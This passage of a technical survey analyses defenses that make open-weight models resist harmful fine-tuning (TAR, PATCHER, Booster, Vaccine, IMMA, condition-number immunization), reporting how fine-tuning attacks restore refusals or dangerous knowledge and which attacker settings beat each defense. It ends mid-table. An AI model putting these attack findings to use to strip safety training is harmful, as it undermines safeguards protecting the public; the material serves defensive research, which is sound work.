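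Finding the robust commitment is also much harder than finding the ordinary one. Gan and colleagues' exact method has to consider every set of near-best replies, and the number of sets doubles with each additional follower action. They prove that even getting within $1/(2n)$ of the best robust payoff is NP-hard, where $n$ is the number of follower actions. The ordinary Stackelberg strategy and the maximin strategy can be poor substitutes. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, both get 1/4 when the follower picks the near-best reply that is worst for the leader, while the robust strategy gets 1/2.

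The bound of $\delta/\Delta$ does not carry over to open weights, because the proof depends on mixing two strategies and a developer publishes only one set of weights. In the earlier example with a hardened model, an attacker got 0 for staying away and −2 for attacking. If $\delta$ is at most 2, the developer is guaranteed its payoff of 7. If $\delta$ is any larger, attacking is among the near-best replies and would leave the developer with −13, so the developer should withhold the model and get 0. The value of the game therefore drops from 7 to 0 as soon as $\delta$ exceeds 2. The drop would be less abrupt if the developer could harden the model a little more for a little more money.

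### Stability under ties

Robust planning matters most when the follower is close to switching replies, and a leader's best mixture usually puts the follower right at the switching point. In the game with the flexible follower, the leader earns more the more often it plays Bottom, until the follower switches to Right. Its best mixture is at this point, where the follower is indifferent. Bulinski and colleagues use this geometry to prove the result mentioned earlier, that in almost all finite games the best commitment is stable if it is a single move and unstable if it is a mixture. They call a commitment unstable if a tie could hurt the leader.

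The potential loss from an unstable commitment is rarely tiny. If the leader's payoffs are random numbers between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that its best commitment is a mixture with a potential loss below $d$ is at most proportional to $d/W$.

Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, had already shown how much a slight uncertainty can reduce the leader's payoff. Their follower doesn't see the leader's mixture and has to estimate it from observed moves. In one game, the leader plays its first move with probability $p$. It gets $p$ if the follower believes this probability is at most one half, and $-p$ otherwise. With a perfectly informed follower, the leader's best choice is $p = 0.5$, which gives it 0.5. But a follower who has seen an odd number of moves, however large, overestimates $p$ half the time, so the same choice gives the leader an average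 of zero.

The leader can recover most of the loss by moving away from the boundary. If it chooses $p = 0.4$ and the follower sees 100 moves, the follower misjudges less than 2% of the time, and the leader averages about 0.39. Muthukumar and Sahai construct similar commitments for larger games and prove that their payoffs approach the Stackelberg value as the number of observations grows. In simulated security games with five targets, these commitments did much better on average than the ordinary Stackelberg ones.

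This fragility doesn't directly affect a developer who releases open weights, because a release is a single move that followers can inspect exactly. According to Muthukumar and Sahai, it also doesn't arise in zero-sum games, where a follower who misreads the leader's strategy can only help the leader. A closed-model provider that randomizes its defenses has more reason to worry, since attackers would have to estimate the odds from experience.

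However, stability under ties is weak protection, because it assumes the leader is right about the payoffs. It means the follower has no equally good reply that would hurt the leader. If the developer estimates that an attack costs 12, releasing the hardened model is stable in this sense, but the developer still loses 13 if the true cost is 4.

Exact ties may also be more common than in games with random payoffs. Bulinski and colleagues discuss followers who get a payoff of 1 if the outcome is good enough and 0 otherwise. Someone who needs a model for one specific harmful task may have payoffs like this. Every attack that produces a good enough model is then equally attractive, and even a single-move commitment can be unstable.

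A similar problem arises when several followers affect each other's payoffs, because they may settle on any of several equilibria. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026), the leader plans for the equilibrium that is worst for it. The followers have little reason to choose the one the leader prefers, since another may be better for all of them.

### When a wrong model helps

A leader occasionally does better with a wrong model of the follower than with the right one. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li) gives an example in which a leader and a follower jointly control a system for five steps. The leader announces a plan for all five steps, but after the third it makes a new plan for the last two. The table shows the leader's costs, which it tries to keep low.

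| Leader's model of the follower | Cost before the new plan | Cost after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,443.2 | 50.7 | 1,493.9 |
| Wrong | 1,227.7 | 162.9 | 1,390.6 |

The leader with the correct model accepted high early costs as part of a five-step plan, then made a new plan instead of carrying out the rest. If it had kept to the original plan, the correct model would have given the lowest cost. In a second example, the leader adjusted its control to the current state at every step, and a wrong model again lowered its cost, from 347.2 to 299.4. It optimized each step while treating its rules for later steps as fixed, which doesn't necessarily minimize the total cost. These cases are exceptions. In 1,000 simulated encounters in which the leader tried to avoid a collision, the correct model came closest to the minimum cost on average.

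A developer that publishes once and never replans cannot benefit from such an error, because the best release for its actual followers does at least as well as any release it would choose for imaginary ones. Some errors are still harmless. For example, a developer that believes attacking the hardened model costs 15, when it actually costs 12, publishes the same model and gets the same payoff as it would with the correct figure.

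### How large an error a margin can cover

A margin of $\delta$ covers an error about the follower's goal if the leader's model values the follower's actual reply at less than $\delta$ below the best reply. In the earlier example based on the game by Muhamed and colleagues, the attacker preferred 50% compliance with good quality, worth 0.4, to 80% compliance with reduced quality, worth 0.2. An attacker who cares only about compliance would value the first attack at 0.4 and the second at 0.7, and so would choose the second. In the developer's model, that choice is only 0.2 below the best, so any $\delta$ above 0.2 covers the error.

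The same attacker might prefer an attack that reaches 95% compliance but lowers the quality score to 2. In the developer's model, this attack is worth −1.15, which is 1.55 below the best. A $\delta$ large enough to cover it would also cover attacks that achieve nothing. The developer would then be planning for nearly every attack on its list, and its guarantee would be close to the maximin payoff.

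If the leader is wrong about how the follower learns, a profitable plan can become a losing one. In the three-action game of the previous section, the leader earned about 1 per round by playing Top for the first half and Bottom for the second, because the follower chose its actions based on its running totals. Suppose the follower instead sees each move before replying, as someone who downloads a model does. It then plays Left against Top and Mid against Bottom, so the leader gets 0 in the first half and −2 in the second, an average of −1. The leader could have earned 0 with a fixed commitment.

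A small error in the developer's estimate of the attack budget can have a large effect. In the parabola example, a follower with $\eta h = 0.01$ still had 60% of the original distance to its optimum left after 50 steps. After 500 steps, less than 1% is left. At the earlier estimate of about one cent per step, the extra 450 steps cost $4.50. A developer who allows for attackers spending $5 more than it expects therefore has to plan for an attack ten times as long. Even if the developer plans for this, the safeguard may be worth very little against an attack of that length.

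### Replies the leader never listed

A robust leader still plans against a list of possible replies, and no margin can cover a reply missing from that list. Standard game theory assumes that all players know every available move. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) drops this assumption and lets each player's description of the game omit moves the player has never thought of. Being unaware of a move differs from thinking it unlikely, because a player can still assign an unlikely move a probability and a payoff and plan for it.

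In an example from *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021), an employer can do a job herself or delegate it to a worker. She knows of two things the worker might do, and delegating is better for her in both cases. But the worker has a third option she doesn't know about, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. She delegates, and he takes it. Planning for the worst reply would still have led her to delegate, because she calculated her maximin payoff from an incomplete list of his options and got it wrong.

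The game behind Muhamed and colleagues' decoy defense leaves out fine-tuning, so no value of $\delta$ would make the developer in that game plan for it. A developer can make the same kind of error about the attacker's budget. If it simulates only attacks of up to 50 steps, a 500-step attack is not among the replies it considers.

Schipper distinguishes learning, in which a player rules out possibilities, from discovery, in which a player adds possibilities it had not thought of. After one round, the employer discovers the third option, and the next time she does the job herself. A developer can make the same kind of discovery when someone breaks its safeguards in a new way. It can then prepare its next model for that attack, but the weights it has already released remain vulnerable.

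## Training a model against simulated fine-tuning

A developer can implement look-ahead by simulating attacks while training the model and changing the model until those attacks do less damage. How well this works depends on how many steps the developer can simulate and how closely the simulated follower resembles the real ones.

### An early version for a small text model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues tried this in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), using a very small version of BERT, a model that classifies text. Their method, Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), blocks one chosen task. The model read short professional biographies, and the goal was to keep it good at recognizing a person's profession while making it hard to train to recognize the person's gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their" because otherwise even an untrained network learned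 the gender task from ten examples.

MLAC has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated adversary fine-tunes the model on the gender task for $K$ steps. The outer loop then changes the starting weights to increase the adversary's loss after those steps, while keeping the loss on professions low. It also tunes the adversary's learning rate and final layer so that the model trains against a strong opponent. A model that always gives the wrong answer has a very high loss, but the gender task has only two answers, so an adversary can get the right ones by swapping the labels. MLAC needed a further correction to address this.

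The aim is to make the pretrained model no more useful to the adversary than an untrained network. With $n$ training examples $D_n$, the advantage of the pretrained weights $\theta$ over random weights $\theta^r$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(\theta) = \max_f M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_f M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

where $f$ is a way of fine-tuning and $M$ measures performance on the harmful task. The adversary chooses the best $f$ in both cases, so the formula compares two best responses. If the result is zero or less, the adversary might as well start from scratch. For a large language model, a developer could settle for less than this, since few adversaries can afford to train one from scratch.

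In the test, the adversary could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps. After MLAC training with 16 simulated steps, the model was about as bad at the gender task as an untrained network. With no simulated steps, the method only removed information about gender from the model as it stood, and fine-tuning brought the ability back, so simulating the follower's learning was essential. But this developer knew the one task it had to block and had data for it. MLAC also trained directly on the profession task, so the experiment doesn't show whether benign followers could still teach the model other things.

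### TAR step by step

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as trained refusals or removed knowledge, and then repeats the following steps.

1. Pick an attack from a prepared list. The list for biosecurity has six attacks, which combine three choices of data with two learning rates.
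2. Copy the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tune the copy for $K = 64$ steps.
3. Measure the damage. At every fourth step, compute a tamper-resistance loss on data the attack did not use, and find its gradient at the attacked weights. The average of these gradients is $g_{\text{TR}}$.
4. Measure ordinary ability in the model without the attack. This second loss increases if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or if its internal activations on that text move away from their original values. Its gradient is $g_{\text{retain}}$.
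5. Discard the attacked copy and update the original weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, g_{\text{TR}} + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, g_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

Because the developer measures during the simulated attack, a single run covers sixteen attacks of different lengths. In the experiments on dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues made 750 such updates, with $\lambda_{\text{retain}} = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 3 or 4.

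The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximized the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps of an attack, but it then fell quickly. Maximizing entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacked model spreads probability over the possible next pieces of text, worked better. Llama 3 chooses among 128,256 pieces, so its entropy is highest, at $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.8$, when all of them are equally likely. With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker made little progress at any of its 64 steps.

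To test the result, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the other two, using 500 steps by default. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The last column shows accuracy on questions about other subjects.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Other subjects, undefended → TAR |
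|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The best of the four other methods in the main comparison let accuracy in biosecurity return to 61.3%. TAR protected much better, but it reduced accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points before any attack.

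Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and with each increase the real attacker needed more steps before its loss began to fall. Protection also depended on which attacks were simulated. One kind of attack brought an earlier version's accuracy in biosecurity back to 58.7%, and adding a short version of that attack to the training reduced the figure to 29.7%. The developer could fix this gap only because it had found it before release.

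Tamirisa and colleagues later corrected an error in their tests. Their software had presented the attack data in orders that also occurred during TAR's training. With new orders, the protection still held for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps it varied from run to run.

### What the first-order shortcut ignores

TAR uses the first-order shortcut described earlier instead of calculating the exact gradient through the attacker's training. The shortcut treats the attack's displacement of the weights, $\delta$, as a constant, which drops the shaping term. Each new simulation produces a new $\delta$, so the developer sees how its last update changed the attack, but it doesn't choose updates in order to change the attack.

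The shortcut can waste much of an update on changes the attacker will undo. Suppose the attacker's loss is a bowl, steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, with $\eta h = 0.1$ in the steep direction and 0.001 in the flat one. After 64 steps, 0.1% of a change in the steep direction remains, compared with 94% of a change in the flat one. If both changes would help the attacked model equally, the exact gradient puts nearly the whole update into the flat direction, while the shortcut divides it equally between the two.

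TAR's results on dangerous knowledge show that the shortcut can still produce a useful defense against an adversarial follower. It is unclear how much better the exact gradient would have done, because calculating it for a model of this size takes so much computation.

### Cheaper simulations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate only one step of the attack. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss on refusals and $h(\theta)$ the loss on harmful answers. Booster minimizes

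$$f(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\|\nabla h(\theta)\|}\right)\right]$$

The bracketed term is how much one harmful step of length $\alpha$ reduces the harmful loss. For small $\alpha$ it is about $\alpha\|\nabla h(\theta)\|$, so Booster searches for weights at which the harmful loss is nearly flat.

Booster also uses the first-order shortcut, but the shortcut introduces less error than it does in TAR. Booster's simulated step always has length $\alpha$, so a change in $\theta$ can change only the step's direction. The step already points in the direction of steepest descent, so turning it slightly barely changes how much the loss falls. For small $\alpha$, the term that the shortcut omits is therefore proportional to $\alpha^2$, while the part that Booster keeps is proportional to $\alpha$.

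Huang and colleagues designed Booster for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Afterwards, 8.3% of the Booster-trained model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 33.7% for a model with ordinary safety training. With 2,500 examples, the figures rose to 50.9% and 75.3%. Simulating a single step gives little information about the loss farther away. Lengthening that step didn't help, and raising its size $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of unsafe answers to 72.4%.

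Vaccine, an earlier method that Huang and colleagues used for comparison, doesn't simulate fine-tuning at all. It trains the model to keep refusing while the training software disturbs its internal activations in the most damaging direction, up to a fixed size. Related methods disturb the weights instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta)$$

Here $L$ is the loss on refusals and $\rho$ is the largest disturbance allowed. Vaccine needs no harmful answers for training and took 1.06 hours, compared with 1.86 hours for Booster. In the test with 1,000 examples, it reduced unsafe answers only to 28.3%. A real follower can also move the weights much farther than a small $\rho$ allows.

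*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) applies a two-level method to image-generating models. The inner level trains the model to draw a forbidden subject, and the outer level changes the weights to make that training fail. Each round takes only one inner step but starts from the previous round's fine-tuned weights, so the simulated follower becomes better trained over time.

They tested IMMA on versions of Stable Diffusion from which other researchers' software had erased one kind of object, such as parachutes or churches. Across ten objects, a classifier recognized the erased object in an average of 1.3% of the images. Brief LoRA training raised this to 45.5% without IMMA, but only to 2.2% with it. However, IMMA also damaged the model's ability to draw unrelated objects, reducing the recognition rate for the other nine from 70.6% to 49.3%.

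### PATCHER: one attack used many times

TAR computes a new displacement for every update and then treats it as a constant. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, computes a displacement once and reuses it for many updates, which makes much longer simulated attacks computationally feasible.

In the attack stage, PATCHER copies the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 300 steps. It stores the difference between the attacked and the original weights as a single vector $\delta$. In the defense stage, it trains the original model on refusals for 1,000 steps with the loss

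$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_+(\theta + \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_+(\theta)$$

where $L_+$ is the loss on refusals. The first term trains the model to refuse even after someone adds the attack vector to its weights, and the second trains it to refuse as released. PATCHER then computes a new vector and starts again, for 15 rounds in total. Giving more weight to the first term made the defense stronger, but with all the weight on it, training became unstable and the model could produce incoherent answers.

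The 15 rounds contain 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defense steps. Simulating a fresh 300-step attack for every defense step would have taken 4.5 million attack steps.

### What the error bound covers

A real attack may be longer than the simulated one. Let $T_{\text{train}}$ be the number of simulated steps and $T_{\text{test}}$ the number of real ones. To protect against the real attack, the developer would need the exact gradient of $L_+$ after $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. PATCHER's gradient differs from it by an error $\sigma$, measured as a share of the exact gradient's length. If PATCHER computes a new attack vector for the current weights, then

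$$\sigma \le \eta M_- T_{\text{test}} + \eta M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}) + O(\eta^2)$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ are the largest curvatures of the harmful loss and the refusal loss along the path. $G$ limits how much steeper the harmful loss can be than the refusal loss, and $O(\eta^2)$ stands for terms that become negligible when the learning rate is small enough.

The second term comes from the step mismatch. It grows linearly with the number of steps the developer failed to simulate, and is zero if the simulated and real attacks have the same length. The first term comes from the first-order shortcut. It grows with the length of the real attack and remains even when the lengths match. For example, if $\eta M_-$ and $\eta M_+ G$ are both 0.001 and the real attack takes 100 steps, the bound is about 19% if the developer simulates 10 steps and about 10% if it simulates all 100.

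These simple sums are accurate only for short runs. The full bound is

$$\sigma \le (1 - \eta M_-)^{-T_{\text{test}}}\,(1 - \eta M_+ G)^{-(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})} - 1$$

In PATCHER's main experiment, the simulated attack had 300 steps and the real one had 2,000. With the same values of 0.001, the bound would allow an error about 40 times as long as the exact gradient. The bound guarantees that the update helps only if the allowed error is shorter than the exact gradient, which would require both values to be under about 0.00019.

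The proof also assumes that both attacks use the same data, the same learning rate and plain gradient descent, but the experiments used new data and an optimizer related to Adam. The assumption about $G$ is also awkward, because the bound may become very loose when the defense succeeds. In that case the attacked model still refuses confidently, so the refusal loss is nearly flat at its weights. The harmful loss may be far steeper by comparison, which would make $G$ very large.

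A second result is that reusing the same vector for $k$ defense steps adds about $\eta^2 M_- M_+ T k$ to the bound, if the simulated and real attacks both have $T$ steps. The increase is tiny if the learning rate $\eta$ and the curvatures $M_-$ and $M_+$ are small. With $\eta M_- = \eta M_+ = 0.0001$, reusing a 300-step vector 1,000 times raises the full bound from 3.0% to 3.4%. If both products are 0.001, the same reuse raises it from 35% to 239%.

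The theory therefore gives a reason to try longer attacks and some reuse, but no way to determine how much of either will work on a real model. In the experiments, 50 simulated steps gave little protection. The defense improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. Longer reuse weakened the defense. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 8.8% when PATCHER kept each vector for 200 steps, 11.0% at 500 and 18.2% at 1,000. The main experiment used 1,000, which required the least computation of the three.

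### How well PATCHER worked

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. After applying each defense, the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school math problems, repeating this with five random seeds. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, scored the answers to harmful requests, and only answers with the worst score counted as successful attacks. The table gives the success rate on AdvBench, one of three sets of requests used, after attacks with harmful examples from three datasets.

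| Defense | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's simulated attacks also used examples from BeaverTails, though not the same ones. The first column therefore shows its performance against a follower much like the one simulated in training. An attacker with Toxic-DPO data succeeded 71.4% of the time, and the gap to ordinary safety training was smaller than the variation between that method's runs. PATCHER's advantage after the Toxic-DPO attack was clearer on the other two sets of requests, at 15.7% versus 25.2% and 57.3% versus 71.1%.

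The size of PATCHER's lead also depends on the judge. After the BeaverTails attack, the average attack success rate over the three sets was 51% for ordinary safety training and 21% for PATCHER with Qwen3-Max as judge, but 21.6% and 16.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. PATCHER had the lowest average with all four alternative judges, but its reduction was only about a quarter, compared with 59% under Qwen3-Max. A student who labeled 650 answers by hand found 137 harmful ones, and Qwen3-Max found 139. The similar totals give some support to Qwen3-Max's counts, but only 108 answers were labeled harmful by both, and the comparison isn't broken down by defense.

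Larger models were harder to protect. On Llama-3-8B, the BeaverTails attack succeeded on AdvBench 56.4% of the time against PATCHER and 90.7% against ordinary safety training. Followers with other training settings could also do much better than the planned follower. On the small Qwen model, a follower with a learning rate five times higher averaged a 64% success rate against PATCHER and 80% against ordinary safety training. PATCHER made almost no difference against a follower with a different training objective, which reached 45% against PATCHER and 47% against ordinary safety training.

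The training had the unplanned benefit of helping against some attacks that change only the prompt. One such automated attack succeeded 15% of the time against PATCHER and 53.5% of the time against ordinary safety training.

### Why TAR's two sets of results differ

TAR kept dangerous knowledge low after hundreds of attack steps in its original tests, but it had the worst results in PATCHER's tests. One reason is that TAR's best results were for removed knowledge, while PATCHER's tests were about refusals. TAR protected refusals only weakly even in its original tests, where Tamirisa and colleagues ran five attacks with Toxic-DPO data. After these attacks, an average of 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded against TAR, compared with 72.5% against the original Llama model. Even before any attack, TAR had raised the success rate from 14.7% to 31.4% and lowered the model's conversation score from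 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The rerun also used different settings from TAR's original refusal experiments. It set the weight on the tamper-resistance loss to 4.0, the value used in most of the knowledge experiments, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues had used 0.1 for refusals. It processed four examples at a time instead of 64, and it started from a model with no safety training instead of one that already refused. To keep the amount of computation similar, the rerun gave TAR 250 updates, compared with 15,000 for ordinary safety training, so the model may never have learned to refuse well. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most.

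The researchers ran out of memory when they tried to train TAR on Llama-3-8B, so *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning* reports results for the model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. The attack's success rate was 80.8%, ten points lower than with ordinary safety training but still far higher than with PATCHER. This figure is probably a fairer measure of TAR than the 91%.

### Computing cost and benign fine-tuning

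Simulated attacks add to the time and memory the developer's training requires, but the developer has to do this training only once. The next table gives the time and memory each defense used in PATCHER's experiments. The last column, which is relevant to benign followers, shows accuracy on school mathematics after LoRA training at a low learning rate.

| Defense | Training time | Memory | Mathematics after LoRA |
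|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 hours | 35 GB | 16.0% |
| Vaccine | 1.33 hours | 36 GB | 29.1% |
| Booster | 3.32 hours | 54 GB | 8.0% |
| TAR | 2.50 hours | 71 GB | not reported |
| PATCHER | 2.25 hours | 44 GB | 16.6% |
| PATCHER, both stages in parallel | 1.55 hours | 91 GB | not reported |

The time given for TAR covers only 250 updates. The 750 updates in its knowledge experiments required at least 48,000 simulated attack steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues trained on eight large graphics processors. The parallel version of PATCHER saves time by attacking a slightly outdated copy of the model while the defense continues. It protected about as well as the non-parallel version on AdvBench, but on BeaverTails the attack success rate rose from 18.1% to 26.1%.

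The mathematics scores suggest a conflict between tamper resistance and easy adaptation. A model whose behavior barely changes when its weights change slightly may also learn little from a benign follower's small updates. Booster, which trains for this insensitivity, had the lowest score. PATCHER reached 29.6% after full fine-tuning but only 16.6% with LoRA, though ordinary safety training did no better with LoRA. The training data in all these runs also contained harmful examples, so the scores don't measure how well a purely benign follower could adapt the model.

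Tamirisa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their biosecurity model on harmless economics texts. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, but only from 28.1% to 30.1% on dangerous biology. A benign follower could therefore teach the model a new subject without undoing the safeguard, at least with a low learning rate and data far from the blocked subject. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that the result can be much worse if some blocked material gets into a benign follower's data, because the model may then lose general ability as well.

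## Slowing down the follower's optimization

TAR and PATCHER work best against followers who resemble the simulated ones. Some researchers have tried to remove this dependence by releasing weights that are slow to train for everyone, or at least for everyone with harmful data. Most of these defenses change the shape of the loss around the released weights so that gradient steps make little progress, and they do this without simulating an attack.

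In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider three ways to slow the follower's optimization. A developer could release the model at a bad local minimum, a point where the harmful loss is high but still lower than at every point nearby. Such points seem to be rare in large networks and are computationally hard to find, and some training methods escape them. A developer could also move the weights far away from harmful ones, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, and methods built to increase the distance have not worked. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss.

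### Why the steepest direction limits the step

A follower cannot make up for low curvature in one direction by raising the learning rate if another direction is steep. Take the loss

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100x^2 + y^2)$$

which is lowest at (0, 0). Its curvature is 100 in the $x$ direction and 1 in the $y$ direction. A gradient step multiplies $x$ by $1 - 100\eta$ and $y$ by $1 - \eta$. With a learning rate of 0.03, $x$ goes from 1 to −2, 4 and −8, and passes 1,000 after ten steps. In general, training diverges on such a bowl if the learning rate is above $2/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. The standard safe choice is $1/\sigma_{\max}$.

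Here the safe choice is 0.01. At this rate $x$ reaches zero in one step, but $y$ shrinks by only 1% per step and needs 459 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If the curvature in the $y$ direction were also 100, one step would be enough for both. If it were 0.01, $y$ would need about 46,000 steps. The condition number $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature, is 100, 1 and 10,000 in these three cases. When $\kappa$ is large, the number of steps grows in proportion to it.

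Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, build their defense on the textbook version of this result. If the loss is a bowl with positive curvature in every direction, then after $t$ steps of gradient descent

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

where $w^*$ is the lowest point. Better optimizers weaken the effect of curvature but do not remove it. Nesterov's method has the best possible guarantee among methods that use only gradients. When the largest curvature rises a hundredfold, the number of steps in its guarantee still rises about tenfold.

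### Slowing only the harmful task

A high condition number for all training would also stop benign followers. Zheng and colleagues therefore define an immunized model by comparing two tasks. Their follower freezes most of the network and trains only a new final layer, a method known as linear probing. The frozen part, called the feature extractor, turns each input into a list of numbers, the features. An immunized extractor has to meet three conditions:

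- On the harmful task, the condition number is much higher with the extractor than it would be if the follower trained on the raw inputs.
- On the other task, the condition number is no higher than with the raw inputs.
- The model still performs well on the other task.

For a linear extractor with weights $\theta$ and a squared-error loss, the curvature matrix of the final layer is

$$H(\theta) = \theta^\top K \theta, \qquad K = X^\top X$$

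where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. $K$ records how strongly the data vary in each direction. The follower's data determine $K$ and the developer chooses $\theta$, but the same $\theta$ has to serve both tasks.

Suppose the inputs have two features. The useful data vary mainly in the first, with strengths of 4 and 1 in $K$, and the harmful data vary mainly in the second, with strengths of 1 and 4. Both datasets have a condition number of 4. If the extractor doubles the second feature, its strength quadruples in both datasets. The useful data then have strengths of 4 and 4, which gives a condition number of 1, while the harmful data have strengths of 1 and 16, which gives a condition number of 16. But if the harmful data also had strengths of 4 and 1, the two condition numbers would be equal whatever the extractor did.

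Zheng and colleagues conclude that immunization fails when harmful and useful data have the same main directions in the same order of strength, because no extractor can then maximize the harmful data's condition number while minimizing the useful data's. This is a little too strong, since relative strengths matter too. If the useful data have strengths of 100 and 1 and the harmful data 2 and 1, an extractor that shrinks the first feature tenfold lowers the useful condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 2 to 50. Immunization is impossible when the strengths are also in the same proportion. Still, a developer who wants to block work on biological weapons without hindering vaccine research probably has two datasets with much in common.

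The experiments used harmless stand-ins for the harmful task. On a dataset of house sales, the useful task was to predict lot size and the stand-in for the harmful one was to predict price. Immunization raised the condition number for the price task 19-fold and cut the one for the lot-size task to about a twentieth of its original value. IMMA, which simulates the follower's training, raised both. Zheng and colleagues also immunized two image classifiers against learning to recognize car models. In a vision transformer, the condition number for the car task rose about eightfold, and accuracy on the original task rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. In the older ResNet18, the condition number for the car task rose only 2.4-fold, and accuracy on the original task fell from 68.2% to 62.4%.

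This definition does not cover followers who fine-tune all the weights, as many adversarial followers do. They change the extractor during training, so the condition number at release no longer determines how fast training goes.

### Steep slopes and plateaus

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that a high condition number is necessary for slow training but not sufficient, because the textbook result gives only an upper bound on the remaining distance to the optimum. Training can be much faster than this bound.

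In the two-dimensional example, the loss at (1, 1) is 50.5. One step with a learning rate of 0.01 leads to (0, 0.99), where the loss is 0.49. The follower has removed 99% of the loss, although the condition number is 100 and the weights have hardly moved along the flat direction. At (0, 10), the loss is almost the same, 50, but one step lowers it only to 49, and after 100 steps it is still 6.7. The second starting point protects much better, because an adversarial follower needs a low harmful loss and does not care how far the weights are from the exact optimum.

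The difference is in the gradient, whose length is about 100 at the first point and 10 at the second. On a bowl like this one, a gradient step lowers the loss by less than $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$, which is about 100 at the first point and 1 at the second. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose releasing models on a plateau, a region where the harmful loss is high but its gradient is small. The plateau also needs a steep direction nearby, which makes long steps diverge. Without it, the follower could cross the plateau by taking longer steps.

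A model can have a small gradient on the harmful task and still be far from learning it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the harmful loss can exceed its minimum by as much as $\|\nabla L\|^2/(2\sigma_{\min})$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature. If that curvature is 0.01 and the gradient has length 1, the loss can be 50 above the minimum. They also train the model on examples of refusals, which keep it away from the harmful optimum.

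BECON adds two kinds of term to ordinary refusal training. One penalizes the drop in harmful loss after a single small training step on harmful data, much as Booster does, with more weight on the examples that react most. The other is meant to raise the condition number. Computing the largest and smallest curvatures of a large language model is infeasible, so BECON splits the harmful examples into small groups and uses the squared length of each group's gradient as a rough substitute. It raises the largest of these values and lowers the smallest.

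Nguyen and colleagues tested the terms separately on Llama-2-7B, which they fine-tuned on school mathematics with 20% harmful examples mixed in. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious questions that a classifier flags. It was 23.9 after ordinary safety training, 20.1 with the condition-number terms alone, 10.4 with the plateau term alone and 3.7 with both. The condition-number terms mattered more with the other two harmless datasets. With movie reviews, they cut the score from 36.3 to 12.5 on their own, and the full method reached 11.2. With news articles, they did as well alone as the full method. Because these terms also work through the sizes of gradients, it is hard to tell how much of their effect comes from the condition number itself. An adaptation of Zheng and colleagues' method to the same language model did no better than ordinary safety training.

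All the defenses eventually failed against followers who had only harmful data and could choose their settings freely. The table shows harmful scores after different numbers of epochs, or passes through the harmful data. RepNoise is an earlier defense designed to turn the model's internal representations of harmful text into noise.

| Defense | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
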